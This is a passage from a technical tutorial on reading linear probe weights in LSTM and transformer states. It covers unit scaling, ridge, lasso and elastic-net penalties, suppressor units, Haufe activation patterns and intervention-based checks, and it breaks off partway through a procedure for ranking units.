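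Giulianelli and colleagues also tested each probe on the other kinds of activation, one step after a distracting noun, and concluded that $h$ and $c$ in the second layer represent number similarly. Some similarity is built in, because the output gate is always positive and tanh keeps the sign, so a unit's hidden value and cell value always have the same sign. A probe can therefore transfer from one to the other even when the right weights for the two differ by a factor of a hundred.

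### Putting units on one scale

A weight depends on the scale of the variable it multiplies. The statistics text *Penalized Models* illustrates this with a model that predicts bill length from flipper length. The coefficient is 0.13 with flippers in millimetres, 3.3 in inches and 130,000 in kilometres, but the predictions are identical.

Units in a recurrent state also differ in scale. One may vary between ±0.9 and another between ±0.0096. The usual remedy is to subtract each unit's mean and divide by its standard deviation, computing both from the training sentences only. Each weight then measures how much the prediction changes when the unit changes by one standard deviation. For an unpenalised probe, multiplying each raw weight by the unit's standard deviation gives the same number. In the example with the nearly shut gate, this gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the cell value and 104 × 0.0096 = 1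 for the hidden value.

Standardising the hidden units makes their weights comparable, but it hides how little some of them varied beforehand. Reporting the raw standard deviations next to the weights lets a reader see which units have large weights but barely vary.

Scaling matters more once the fit includes a penalty. Ridge regression adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error, so a weight of 104 adds a large penalty and a weight of 0.5 adds almost none. With 1,000 sentences and $\lambda = 1$, the weight on the raw hidden value drops from 104 to 8.8, while the weight on the cell value stays at 0.5. The probe on $h$ now outputs ±0.085 instead of ±1. Every sign is still correct, so its accuracy is 100%, but the share of the variance it reproduces falls from 1 to 0.16.

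Standardising first makes the penalty treat units alike, however much their values vary. For a map of what the network receives through $h$, it makes more sense to fit the penalised probe on raw values, which all lie between −1 and 1, and multiply the weights by the standard deviations afterwards. The penalty then reduces the contribution of units whose values vary little. The case for standardising first is stronger for cell values, which have no fixed range. Either way, the penalty should exclude the constant $b$, which only sets the average prediction.

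### Why faint directions get large weights

The difference between two units can also be faint. If the units almost always move together, their difference hardly varies, and a linear probe can put a large weight on it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) calculates how large that weight can be.

They describe the state by its principal components instead of its units. These are directions in the space of states, each a weighted sum of units, chosen so that the state's coordinates along different components are uncorrelated across the dataset. Let $z_j$ be example $j$'s coordinate along one component and $f_j$ the value to predict, both with their means subtracted. Because the components are uncorrelated, the squared error contains no terms that mix their weights, and one can find each weight separately by minimising

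$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w \Big(\lambda + \sum_j z_j^2\Big) = \sum_j f_j z_j$$

Dividing both sides by $n$, the number of examples, turns the two sums into a variance and a covariance, so

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance of the component with the target and the variance is the component's own. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares.

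In a finite sample of $n$ examples, a component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it, typically of size $\sigma_v \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Least squares divides this covariance by $\sigma_v^2$, so the typical weight is $\sigma_f / (\sigma_v \sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_v$ approaches zero. The table gives typical weights for 10,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1.

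| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Least-squares weight | Weight with $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Unrelated and faint | 0.001 | 0.00001 (typical) | 10 | 0.001 |

Under least squares, the unrelated component gets twenty times the weight of the related one. With the penalty, it gets about a five-hundredth of the related one's weight. The score barely reflects this difference, because a weight of 10 on a component with a standard deviation of 0.001 moves the prediction by only 0.01. The variance this adds to the prediction is a ten-thousandth of the target's variance, and it would be the same for an unrelated component of any other size.

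Standardising each unit does not solve this. Suppose two standardised units have a correlation of 0.9999 with each other and 0.5 with the target. All the weight should go on their average, which gives each unit 0.25. But the component that measures their difference has a standard deviation of just 0.01. With 10,000 examples, sampling noise typically gives that component a least-squares weight of about 1, which adds ±0.71 to the individual units. The units might then get weights of 0.96 and −0.46, although they carry practically the same signal, and in another sample these weights could be swapped. With $\lambda = 100$ the weights would be about 0.26 and 0.24.

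Researchers who train linear readouts on random recurrent networks have long known about this problem. In *A Practical Guide to Applying Echo State Networks*, Lukoševičius (2012) warns that large readout weights amplify tiny differences between units and make the readout sensitive to small departures from the training conditions. He recommends ridge regression as the default and notes that adding noise to the state has a similar effect. Adding independent noise of variance $s^2$ to every unit raises the variance along every component by $s^2$, so the ridge penalty $\lambda$ divided by the number of examples $n$ corresponds to $s^2$. A penalty of 100 with 10,000 examples therefore gives roughly the weights one would get if every unit had extra noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which would almost completely hide a signal of ±0.0096, about a tenth of that size.

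Ridge therefore shrinks real but faint signals as well as accidental ones. This is a drawback when testing whether the state contains the property at all, but an advantage when looking for the units that pass it on in a form other parts of the network could easily read.

Probes for yes-or-no labels such as subject number usually pass the weighted sum through $\sigma$. If such a probe can separate singular from plural perfectly on the training sentences, larger weights always improve the fit. With the hidden value at ±0.0096, a weight of 104 gives the correct label a probability of 0.73, and a weight of 477 gives it 0.99. Without a penalty on large weights, there is no best weight, and the weight in the map depends on when the researcher stopped training.

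### What the penalty does to a probe's causal effect

Emneby and colleagues also tested whether the penalty changes how much a probe's direction affects the network's output. They compared least-squares and ridge probes with directions from distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction by gradient descent so that swapping the activation's component along it between two inputs changes the output in the intended way. Because DAS optimises only for this effect, and not for how well the direction decodes the property, it can serve as a reference for both kinds of probe.

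Emneby and colleagues first studied a four-layer transformer that other researchers had trained on the output of a hidden Markov model. This random process moves between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a model must track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called the belief. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for the belief on every sequence of one to eight symbols. To test a probe, they shifted the activation just enough to change the probe's output to a different belief, then compared the transformer's next-symbol probabilities with those implied by the new belief.

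The second network was Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. Its prompts had the form "[name] was born in 19", so the model's next digit gave the decade. Using 8,000 prompts, the probes predicted the person's true birth year from the 4,096 activations at the last token of the name in layer 8. For the test, Emneby and colleagues took the activations' component along the probe's direction from one person's prompt, put it into another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to the first person's.

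Both losses in the table are mean squared errors. The angle is 0° if a direction coincides with the DAS direction and 90° if the two are perpendicular. For the belief, each method yields a plane instead of a single direction, so the angle is the larger of the two principal angles between the planes.

| Network and method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
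|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Markov model, ridge ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Markov model, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge ($\lambda = 10{,}000$) | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probes had the lowest probe loss on both networks, but intervening with them had almost no effect on the output. On Llama, their intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes decoded less accurately, but intervening with them was nearly as effective as using DAS, even though the network's output was used only to choose $\lambda$ and not to train the probes.

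Part of the reason is that on Llama the standard deviation along the least-squares direction was 0.14, compared with about 2 along the ridge direction, so swapping the component hardly changed the activation. This probe has the same problem as the one that needs a weight of 104. A faint direction could still matter if later layers amplified it, and a combination of components might change the output even if single ones do not. To check, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS on only the 100 components that the least-squares probe for Llama weighted most. DAS found no direction among them that changed the output, but they held only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the check is incomplete for Llama. On the Markov model, seven components held over 99.9% of the squared weight, and DAS found no such direction among them either.

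Ridge gave little weight to Llama's largest principal component, even though that component's variance was 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction. The formula for $w$ explains this, since a component with no covariance with the target gets no weight at any penalty, however large its variance.

Testing on held-out data exposed the bad probe on Llama but not on the Markov model. On Llama, the least-squares probe fitted on 80% of the prompts had a loss of 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's losses were 0.27 and 0.28. On the Markov model, the least-squares probe did better than ridge on held-out sequences, with a loss of 0.00043 against 0.0049, yet it still had no effect on the output. The covariance it relied on was apparently real and repeatable, but the network did not use those directions.

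The Markov result may be partly due to numerical precision. A single component with a variance of $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation, $10^{-9}$, is smaller than the rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number near 1. If the activations had that precision, the probe was partly fitted to rounding errors. The example would then be less typical of what networks represent, but it is still a good reason not to interpret weights from an unpenalised fit.

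Emneby and colleagues conclude that one should choose $\lambda$ by its effect on interventions. They fitted ridge probes for about a dozen values of $\lambda$, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and kept the value that gave the lowest intervention loss. As $\lambda$ grew, the probe loss rose steadily, but the intervention loss first fell and then rose. Choosing by in-sample probe loss would therefore always select no penalty, while the variance along the direction keeps increasing with $\lambda$, so choosing by that would always select the largest penalty.

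For subject number in an LSTM, one would fit a probe for each $\lambda$ on the states at one step, swap the component along the probe's direction between singular and plural sentences, and measure how often the model's choice of verb changes to match. The sentences used to choose $\lambda$ should be separate from those used to report the effect, or the map will look better confirmed than it is.

The evidence for this advice is still thin. *Pretty Linear Liars* is a workshop paper on two transformers, and neither its experiments nor its theory deals specifically with recurrent states. It covers regression probes with numerical targets, whereas subject number calls for a classifier. The theory shows only that least squares inflates faint directions, not that ridge finds the directions a network uses. Even the best ridge probe on Llama left about half of the intervention loss. The argument against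 unpenalised weights follows from the formula for $w$ and would hold for an LSTM too, so it is much stronger than the argument that a well-chosen ridge penalty yields the right weights.

### Units that duplicate one another

Penalties other than ridge are also used, and they can produce very different maps when several units carry the same signal. This duplication is likely in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, point out that such a network may learn the same process in two places, because it has to work when one of them is off.

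Imagine that 50 units are exact copies of each other and that the probe needs a total weight of 1 on their common signal.

| Penalty | Weights on the 50 copies |
|---|---|
| None | Any split that sums to 1, including large weights with opposite signs |
| Ridge (squared weights) | About 0.02 each |
| Lasso (absolute weights) | Any split without opposite signs, so one copy may take everything |
| Elastic net (both) | Equal shares, or zero for all of them |

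Ridge splits the weight equally among identical units because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is 0.02 for fifty weights of 0.02 but 1 for a single weight of 1. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* gives the general rule that each of $k$ identical predictors gets $1/k$ of the weight that one of them would get alone. These weights are stable, but ranking units by them is misleading. Suppose a 51st unit carries a different signal, which varies just as much and needs a weight of only 0.1. It contributes a hundredth as much variance to the prediction as the signal in the copies, yet its weight is five times that of any copy. Adding up the weights of units that move together would avoid this mistake.

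With lasso, the total weight on copies of a predictor stays fixed, but its split among them is arbitrary. Kremers (2024) notes in *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability* that repeating a predictor changes neither the lasso's penalty nor its predictions, although the individual coefficients may shift. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, gives an example with ten predictors and five observations. At the same penalty, one algorithm selected four predictors and another selected three, and both solutions were optimal. The fourth predictor had a weight of 0.497 in one solution and 0 in the other.

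Tibshirani proves that all lasso solutions to a given problem make the same predictions, have the same sum of absolute weights and never give the same predictor weights of opposite sign. He also proves that if the predictors come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability 1. Activations are nearly continuous, so a lasso probe on an LSTM will usually have a unique solution. But when predictors are near-copies of each other, tiny differences between them decide which one gets the weight. A simulation in *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* used four predictors with pairwise correlations of 0.8. The review suggests that lasso and related methods may pick a random subset of the four. The median score for ranking cases correctly was 0.868 for lasso and 0.872 for ridge, so it would have been hard to detect a random choice from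 accuracy alone.

Elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) introduced it and described its grouping effect, in which strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave the model together. According to *An Introduction to glmnet*, the guide to a widely used fitting program, an elastic net that is almost pure lasso behaves much like lasso but avoids the erratic results that extreme correlations cause.

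For this reason, Lees and colleagues used elastic net to fit probes on the 64 cell values of an LSTM that predicts river flow in 669 British catchments from weather data. Although the LSTM had never received soil moisture or snow depth, the probes predicted soil moisture with median correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 in the top three soil layers and 0.77 in the deepest.

A penalty can set all of a probe's weights to zero even when the network's state contains the information the probe is meant to find. Lees and colleagues first fitted their snow probe to all 669 catchments, only 33 of which had significant snow, and every unit got a weight of exactly zero. When they fitted the probe to the snowy catchments alone, using the same LSTM, its median correlation with snow depth was 0.84. One of the cell values with the largest weights visibly followed the winter snow.

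The zeros follow from the elastic net objective. In their notation, an overall penalty $\alpha = 1$ and a lasso share $\rho = 0.15$ set all weights to zero whenever no unit's covariance with the target exceeds $\alpha\rho = 0.15$ in size. Across hundreds of catchments with hardly any snow, the covariances evidently stayed below that threshold. A zero in a lasso or elastic net map thus means that the unit's covariance with the part of the target left unexplained by the other units was too small for the penalty and dataset used, so the unit may still carry the information.

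Ridge is the safest starting point for a map that ranks many units. Elastic net suits a researcher who wants a shorter list and has reason to think most units are irrelevant. Lasso can find a small set of units that are enough to decode the property, but the units it leaves out may be just as informative.

### Enough examples at every step

A least-squares probe needs more examples than units to have a unique solution. With fewer, as Tibshirani explains, there is always some unit whose weight is positive in one perfect fit and negative in another. Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts for 4,096 activations so that their least-squares probe would be unique, but its weights were still useless for steering.

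The table can have far more rows than distinct examples. Lakretz and colleagues had 2,400 sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" for 650 units, but they drew the subjects from only 20 nouns, the prepositions from 5 and the locations from 10. After "the boys", the network has processed only "the" and one of 20 nouns in the singular or plural, so the 2,400 rows for this step contain just 40 different states. There are 200 after the preposition, and the second "the" adds none. Most rows can't differ until the second noun, when there are 4,000 possible combinations.

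With a separate probe for each step, every probe before "car" would then have fewer distinct states to train on than units. Without a penalty, the weights of those probes would be arbitrary. A unique lasso solution never has more nonzero weights than there are distinct examples, so lasso could select at most 40 units at "boys", however many units carried number there. The vocabulary alone could therefore explain a map that showed few units at the subject and many at the second noun. Adding sentences would help only if they used new nouns.

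The formula for $w$ also shows that the strength of a ridge penalty depends on $\lambda/n$, not $\lambda$. A penalty of 100 is ten times as strong with 1,000 examples as with 10,000. To compare weights across steps with different numbers of examples, one should hold $\lambda/n$ fixed. How to do this depends on the software, because some programs add up the squared errors and others average them. Lees and colleagues used the averaged version, which already divides by $n$, so there $\lambda$ itself should be held fixed.

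Trying many penalties takes little computation. Lukoševičius notes that the best value can vary by many orders of magnitude, which makes a logarithmic grid sensible, and that one can test each value on stored states without rerunning the network. Ridge regression requires storing only the sums of products between units and between each unit and the target. The tables of these sums do not grow with the data, so a single pass through a large corpus is enough.

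### Refitting on new samples and new networks

Refitting the probe on resampled data shows which weights depend on the particular sample. This means drawing a sample of the same size from the original sentences, with replacement, fitting the probe again, and repeating this perhaps a hundred times. A unit belongs on the map only if its weight keeps its sign and roughly its size across these fits. The two nearly identical units from the earlier example, with weights of 0.96 and −0.46, would fail this test under least squares, because which one is positive changes from sample to sample. With the ridge penalty, both would have stable weights of about 0.25 and pass.

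One should resample the unit that limits the variety of the data. If the sentences use only 20 subject nouns, for example, one should resample nouns and include all the sentences for each noun drawn. Resampling sentences instead would keep nearly all the nouns in every sample and make the weights look more stable than they are. The scaling, $\lambda/n$ and the time step should stay the same across resamples, so that any change in the weights comes from the data.

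Weights can be stable across resamples and still not reflect what the network uses. In the Markov model experiment, the least-squares probe was fitted to every possible sequence, so it had no sampling error, yet its direction had no effect on the network. Resampling can rule out weights that arise by chance, but not weights that come from repeatable covariances the network does not use. It also cannot remove the weight on a suppressor unit, which carries no information about the property but cancels noise in another unit.

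Retraining the network with a different random seed tests whether a finding extends beyond one trained network. A unit's index means nothing outside its own network, so the same pattern can recur in different units. Lakretz and colleagues found that units 776 and 988 of their language model largely handled grammatical number over long distances, and they report that their key findings also held for other seeds and settings. In their case, the pattern to look for in a retrained network is a few units that carry number over long distances. For probe weights, the equivalent is to compare how many units hold most of the weight, in which layer and at which steps.

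Lees and colleagues show results for one LSTM and say that their findings were robust to other seeds. That supports their claim that such networks track soil moisture, but it does not show whether the weight is as concentrated in the other networks as in the one they display. Lukoševičius observed that performance varies more between small random networks than between large ones, so generalising from a small network's map requires more retraining runs. He also advises choosing the penalty separately for each network. Applying one network's $\lambda$ to all of them could make the weights look more concentrated in some networks than in others only because their activations differ in scale.

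## Correcting weights for correlated units

Standardising the units, penalising large weights and refitting on new samples can make a probe's weights stable. But a unit that holds no information about the subject's number can still have one of the largest weights, and a unit that clearly holds this information can have a weight of zero. This happens because the units of a recurrent state are correlated, and a probe uses the correlations to cancel noise.

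### A unit that only cancels noise

Suppose that unit 1 carries the subject's number $s$ mixed with an unrelated quantity $d$, perhaps how far the network has got in the sentence, and that unit 2 carries only $d$:

$$h_1 = s + d, \qquad h_2 = d$$

Here $s$ is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, equally often, and $d$ is independent of $s$, with mean 0 and variance 1. Unit 2 alone does not predict number. If $d$ is normally distributed, unit 1 alone predicts number correctly 84% of the time. But $h_1 - h_2 = s$, so a probe with weights (1, −1) is always correct. A map of the sizes of these weights would show number equally in both units.

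Unit 2 is a suppressor unit. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for age. Age therefore gets a weight even though it is unrelated to the disease.

Adding openings of different lengths to the sentences stops a probe from using word position as a clue to the label, but the probe can still subtract position from a unit that mixes position with number.

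Small changes to the example produce other misleading weights. In the last row, $e$ is extra noise with variance 1.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Best weights | Covariance of each unit with $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s + d$ | $d$ | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| $s + d$ | $0.5s + d$ | (2, −2) | (1, 0.5) |
| $s + d$ | $s + d + e$ | (0.5, 0) | (1, 1) |

In the middle row, unit 2 is higher for plural subjects but has a negative weight. In the last row, unit 2 is a noisy copy of unit 1 and varies with number just as much, but its weight is zero because it adds nothing to what unit 1 provides.

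*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) described the problem for researchers who decode brain activity from many electrodes or small volumes of tissue. In one example, the first channel's correlation with the label is 0.83 and the second's is 0.04, which is sampling noise. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

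Part of that factor of two comes from scale, because the second channel varies much less. After standardising, its weight would be a little under half of the first channel's. But standardising doesn't always lower a suppressor's rank. If ten units each carry $s + d$ plus independent noise of variance 1, and an eleventh carries only $d$, the best probe gives the ten units equal weights. It gives the eleventh a weight ten times as large, with the opposite sign, to cancel $d$ in all of them. After standardising, the eleventh unit's weight is still nearly six times that of any other.

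### From weights to a pattern

A probe computes the property from the units, which Haufe and colleagues call a backward model. Their correction converts it into a forward model, which describes each unit in terms of the probe's output:

$$h_i = a_i \hat{s} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\hat{s} = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots$ is the probe's weighted sum (before $\sigma$, if the probe has one), and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of $h_i$ that is uncorrelated with $\hat{s}$. All variables have their means subtracted. The numbers $a_i$ form the activation pattern.

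To find $a_i$, multiply both sides by $\hat{s}$ and average over the examples. The term with $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$\text{Cov}(h_i, \hat{s}) = a_i \, \text{Var}(\hat{s})$$

Because $\hat{s}$ is a weighted sum of units, its covariance with unit $i$ is the same weighted sum of that unit's covariances with all the units. If $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the state, then

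$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{\text{Var}(\hat{s})}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat{s}) = w^\top \Sigma_h w$$

Each $a_i$ is the slope one would get by regressing unit $i$ on the probe's output. For the two-unit example, the variances of the units are 2 and 1, their covariance is 1, and the output $s$ has variance 1, so

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

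The suppressor drops out. In the version with eleven units, the ten carriers get equal entries and the eleventh gets zero.

The pattern depends on the weights only through the probe's output. When several units duplicate one another, lasso splits the weight among them arbitrarily, but every solution produces the same output and therefore has the same pattern.

The size of a covariance entry still depends on the unit's scale. A hidden value of ±0.0096 behind a nearly shut gate has a covariance of 0.0096 with number but a correlation of 1, while Unit 1 in the example has a covariance of 1 and a correlation of 0.71. Covariance therefore better shows how strong a signal the rest of the network receives, and correlation better shows how reliably the unit alone indicates the property. Haufe and colleagues generally prefer covariance, but warn that it can peak at channels that fluctuate very widely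 and correlate only slightly with the label.

### The same map without a probe

For an unpenalised least-squares probe, all this arithmetic leads back to something much simpler. Let $c_i$ be the covariance of unit $i$ with the label. The least-squares weights are the solution of $\Sigma_h w = c$, and putting this into the formula for the pattern gives

$$a = \frac{c}{\text{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

Each unit's entry in the pattern is proportional to its covariance with the label, $c_i$, which can be computed without fitting a model. With labels of +1 and −1 in equal numbers, $c_i$ is half the difference between the unit's average activation in plural and in singular sentences. Haufe and colleagues prove this equivalence and conclude that, for interpretation, a least-squares decoder provides nothing beyond a channel-by-channel analysis.

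Computing the covariances directly also works when the data don't determine the weights. Lakretz and colleagues' sentences give only 40 different states after "the boys", too few to determine 650 weights, but each unit's covariance with number can still be computed. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.16 of the unit's standard deviation. If 650 independent units carried no information about number, the largest covariance among them would typically be around half a standard deviation, so small covariances at that step are unreliable.

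Ridge, lasso and logistic probes have patterns that differ somewhat from the plain covariances. For ridge, the weights satisfy $(\Sigma_h + \frac{\lambda}{n} I) w = c$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so

$$\Sigma_h w = c - \frac{\lambda}{n} w$$

A suppressor has $c_i = 0$ but a nonzero weight, so it gets a nonzero entry in the pattern. The table shows the calculation for the two-unit example.

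| $\lambda/n$ | Weights | Probe's output | Unit 2's pattern entry relative to unit 1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | $s$ | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.84, −0.76) | $0.84s + 0.08d$ | 8% |
| 1 | (0.40, −0.20) | $0.40s + 0.20d$ | 33% |

The penalty stops the probe from cancelling $d$ completely, so any unit that varies with the leftover $d$ appears in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues note that a pattern can be no more accurate than the signal the decoder extracts. They still recommend penalties when data are scarce, because a probe that overfits extracts the signal even less accurately. When labels are available, computing the pattern from their covariance with the units avoids this error entirely, so the penalty can be chosen for other reasons, such as the effect of interventions.

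A probe is useful mainly because it adds a held-out score to the covariances with the label. The covariance of unit 1 with number is 1 whether or not unit 2 exists, but only a probe shows that the two units together determine number perfectly, while unit 1 alone predicts it correctly 84% of the time. Haufe and colleagues suggest checking the decoding accuracy before deciding whether to interpret a pattern. The probe's weights also identify the suppressors, which the covariances cannot do. Finally, a trained probe can supply $\hat{s}$ for unlabelled text, provided it still works there, so one can compute the pattern on a much larger corpus.

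Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, argue for using a model's output instead of the true label, because the label describes the task and not the model. That makes sense when the model is the object of study. But when a probe is used to map an LSTM, the probe's mistakes are irrelevant, so the covariance with the label is the more direct measure.

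### Tests with known answers

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data, where they knew which channels carried the signal. They arranged 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal occupied the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor occupied the upper left and upper right corners. The signal made up 10% of the data, the distractor 60% and random correlated noise 30%. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, fitted logistic regression to each, and correlated the resulting maps with the true signal pattern.

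| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Each channel's covariance with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Activation patterns, with or without a penalty | 0.96–0.99 |

Every set of weights had large values in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These values recurred across the 100 datasets and would have passed a significance test. The plain correlations did worse than the covariances because the distractor lowered the correlations in the upper left corner, although the signal was just as strong there as in the lower left.

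Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the two-unit case exactly. One feature is the label plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$. The other is pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma_2$, and the correlation between the two noises is $r$. The weights of the best possible classifier then have the ratio

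$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{r \sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

This is minus the slope for predicting the first feature's noise from the second feature, so the classifier subtracts the part of that noise that the second feature predicts. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's.

Wilming and colleagues then derived how much importance more than ten explanation methods assign to the suppressor. The activation pattern assigns it zero, as do a few other methods that account for correlations in the data. The classifier's weights assign it nonzero importance, as do the widely used methods LIME and SHAP, which score features for individual predictions. Shuffling the suppressor's values or setting its weight to zero makes the classifier worse, so these tests also make it look important.

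That last result matters when checking a map by deleting units from the probe's input. In the example with $h_1 = s + d$ and $h_2 = d$, deleting unit 2 lowers the probe's accuracy from 100% to 84%, although unit 2 holds no information about number. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the probe relies on a unit, but doesn't establish that the unit carries the property.

The proof covers a linear classifier with two features, one of which is a suppressor unrelated to the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will often carry a little of the signal, in which case the correct importance is unclear.

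*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) had already compared many of these methods in simulations on the 8 × 8 grid. The simulations used 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a pixel with signal above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were almost perfect, the activation pattern's score approached 1. LIME and the shuffling methods levelled off at around 0.6. The classifiers' weights were again large in the upper right corner.

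Patterns have an advantage in both simulations, because the researchers count a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the label, which is close to what a pattern measures. That criterion is right for claims about which units carry subject number, but not for claims about which units the network depends on.

The evidence is more mixed for nonlinear classifiers. PatternLocal, a method by Gjølbye and colleagues, fits a linear approximation to the classifier around a single image, then uses the covariances among similar images to convert the approximation's weights into a pattern. They tested it on XAI-TRIS, a 2024 benchmark of 40,000 images, each 64 × 64 pixels. Each image contains T- or L-shaped blocks in noise, and in half the scenarios the noise is smoothed, which turns background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal was clearly the best method in most nonlinear scenarios,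 but when the blocks could move and rotate in smoothed noise, it did no better than simple edge detectors, and sometimes worse.

Gjølbye and colleagues also used a 2024 dataset of brain scans with artificial lesions, with 2,500 training images of 16,384 pixels each. They measured error as how far the importance would have to be moved to match the lesions, as a share of the maximum distance. The error was 0.166 for PatternLocal, 0.171 for LIME and 0.101 for integrated gradients, a method that uses no covariances. PatternLocal came first only when they restricted the comparison to the image regions with the highest importance. They had also tuned its settings against the true answers, while several competitors had no settings to tune. A linear probe doesn't need the local approximation, so these results don't count against the basic formula, but they are a reason to be cautious about patterns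 for nonlinear probes.

All of these tests used images or simulated recordings. They show that suppressors can ruin a map of weights, but not how common suppressors are in the state of a trained LSTM.

### What patterns include and leave out

A pattern includes every unit that varies with the probe's output, even units that only receive a copy of the information. Recurrent connections can create many such copies. Suppose only unit 1 carries number after "boys", and we ignore the function $f$ in the plain recurrent update. One word later, every unit $i$ contains $W_{i1} s$, where $W_{i1}$ is its connection from unit 1. If none of these connections is zero, all 650 units covary with number, in proportion to the first column of $W$. The pattern at "near" then mostly shows where unit 1's connections lead, and some of the units it highlights may have no influence on the verb.

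Patterns also depend on the sentences used to compute them. In Lakretz and colleagues' balanced set, a unit that tracks only the number of the latest noun has no covariance with the subject's number at "car". In a corpus where the two nouns match in number in 75% of sentences, their numbers have a correlation of 0.5, and the same unit's entry in the pattern is half that of an equally strong subject unit. Haufe and colleagues warn that a map for one brain process will typically also highlight channels related to other processes correlated with it.

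If the competing property is known, one can decode both properties and use the general form of the correction, which multiplies by the inverse covariance matrix of the outputs instead of dividing by $\text{Var}(\hat{s})$. If the probe decodes both numbers perfectly, the latest-noun unit's entry for subject number is zero. The correction fails if the two nouns always match in number.

A unit with a zero in the pattern can still affect the network's output. If the LSTM's output layer also computes something like $h_1 - h_2$, disabling unit 2 would disturb the choice of verb, even though unit 2 carries no information about the subject. A large entry doesn't show that the network uses the unit, because the pattern is computed only from the states and labels, not from the network's output.

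### When to report weights, patterns or both

Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that no single explanation can answer every question about a model, and that researchers should first define what they want to know. Comparing each unit's weight with its pattern entry distinguishes several cases that cannot be told apart from either map alone. The weight is standardised and the pattern entry is expressed as a correlation, so neither depends on the unit's scale.

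| Weight | Pattern entry | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The unit carries the property and the probe relies on it |
| Large | Near zero | Suppressor unit |
| Near zero | Large | The unit varies with the property, but other units make it redundant for the probe |
| Near zero | Near zero | No sign of the property in this unit for this dataset and a linear probe |

A paper claiming that particular units carry a property should report the pattern or the plain covariance with the label, together with the probe's held-out score. It should report the weights alone only when the probe itself is the subject, for example when someone else will use it to decode new states. The pattern cannot replace the weights in that case, because decoding with the pattern (1, 0) in the two-unit example brings accuracy back down to 84%. If the weights are part of the evidence for a location,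 the paper should report both the weights and the pattern, and should not list units with large weights but pattern entries near zero as carriers.

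## Ranking units by their probe weights

People who read probe weights usually sort the 650 units by the size of their weights and make a claim about the few at the top, for example that ten units carry the subject's number. For this to be true, those ten units have to predict number well by themselves, and most other sets of ten have to do worse. Refitting the probe on only those ten units, and then on other sets of ten, tests both conditions.

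### From a ranking to a curve

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets by sentence, and preferably by subject noun as well.
2. Fit a penalised probe to all the units and sort them by the absolute value of their standardised weights. The sign only tells whether a unit pushes the prediction towards plural or singular.
3. For k = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and so on, fit a new probe to the top k units alone, choosing its penalty on the validation set.
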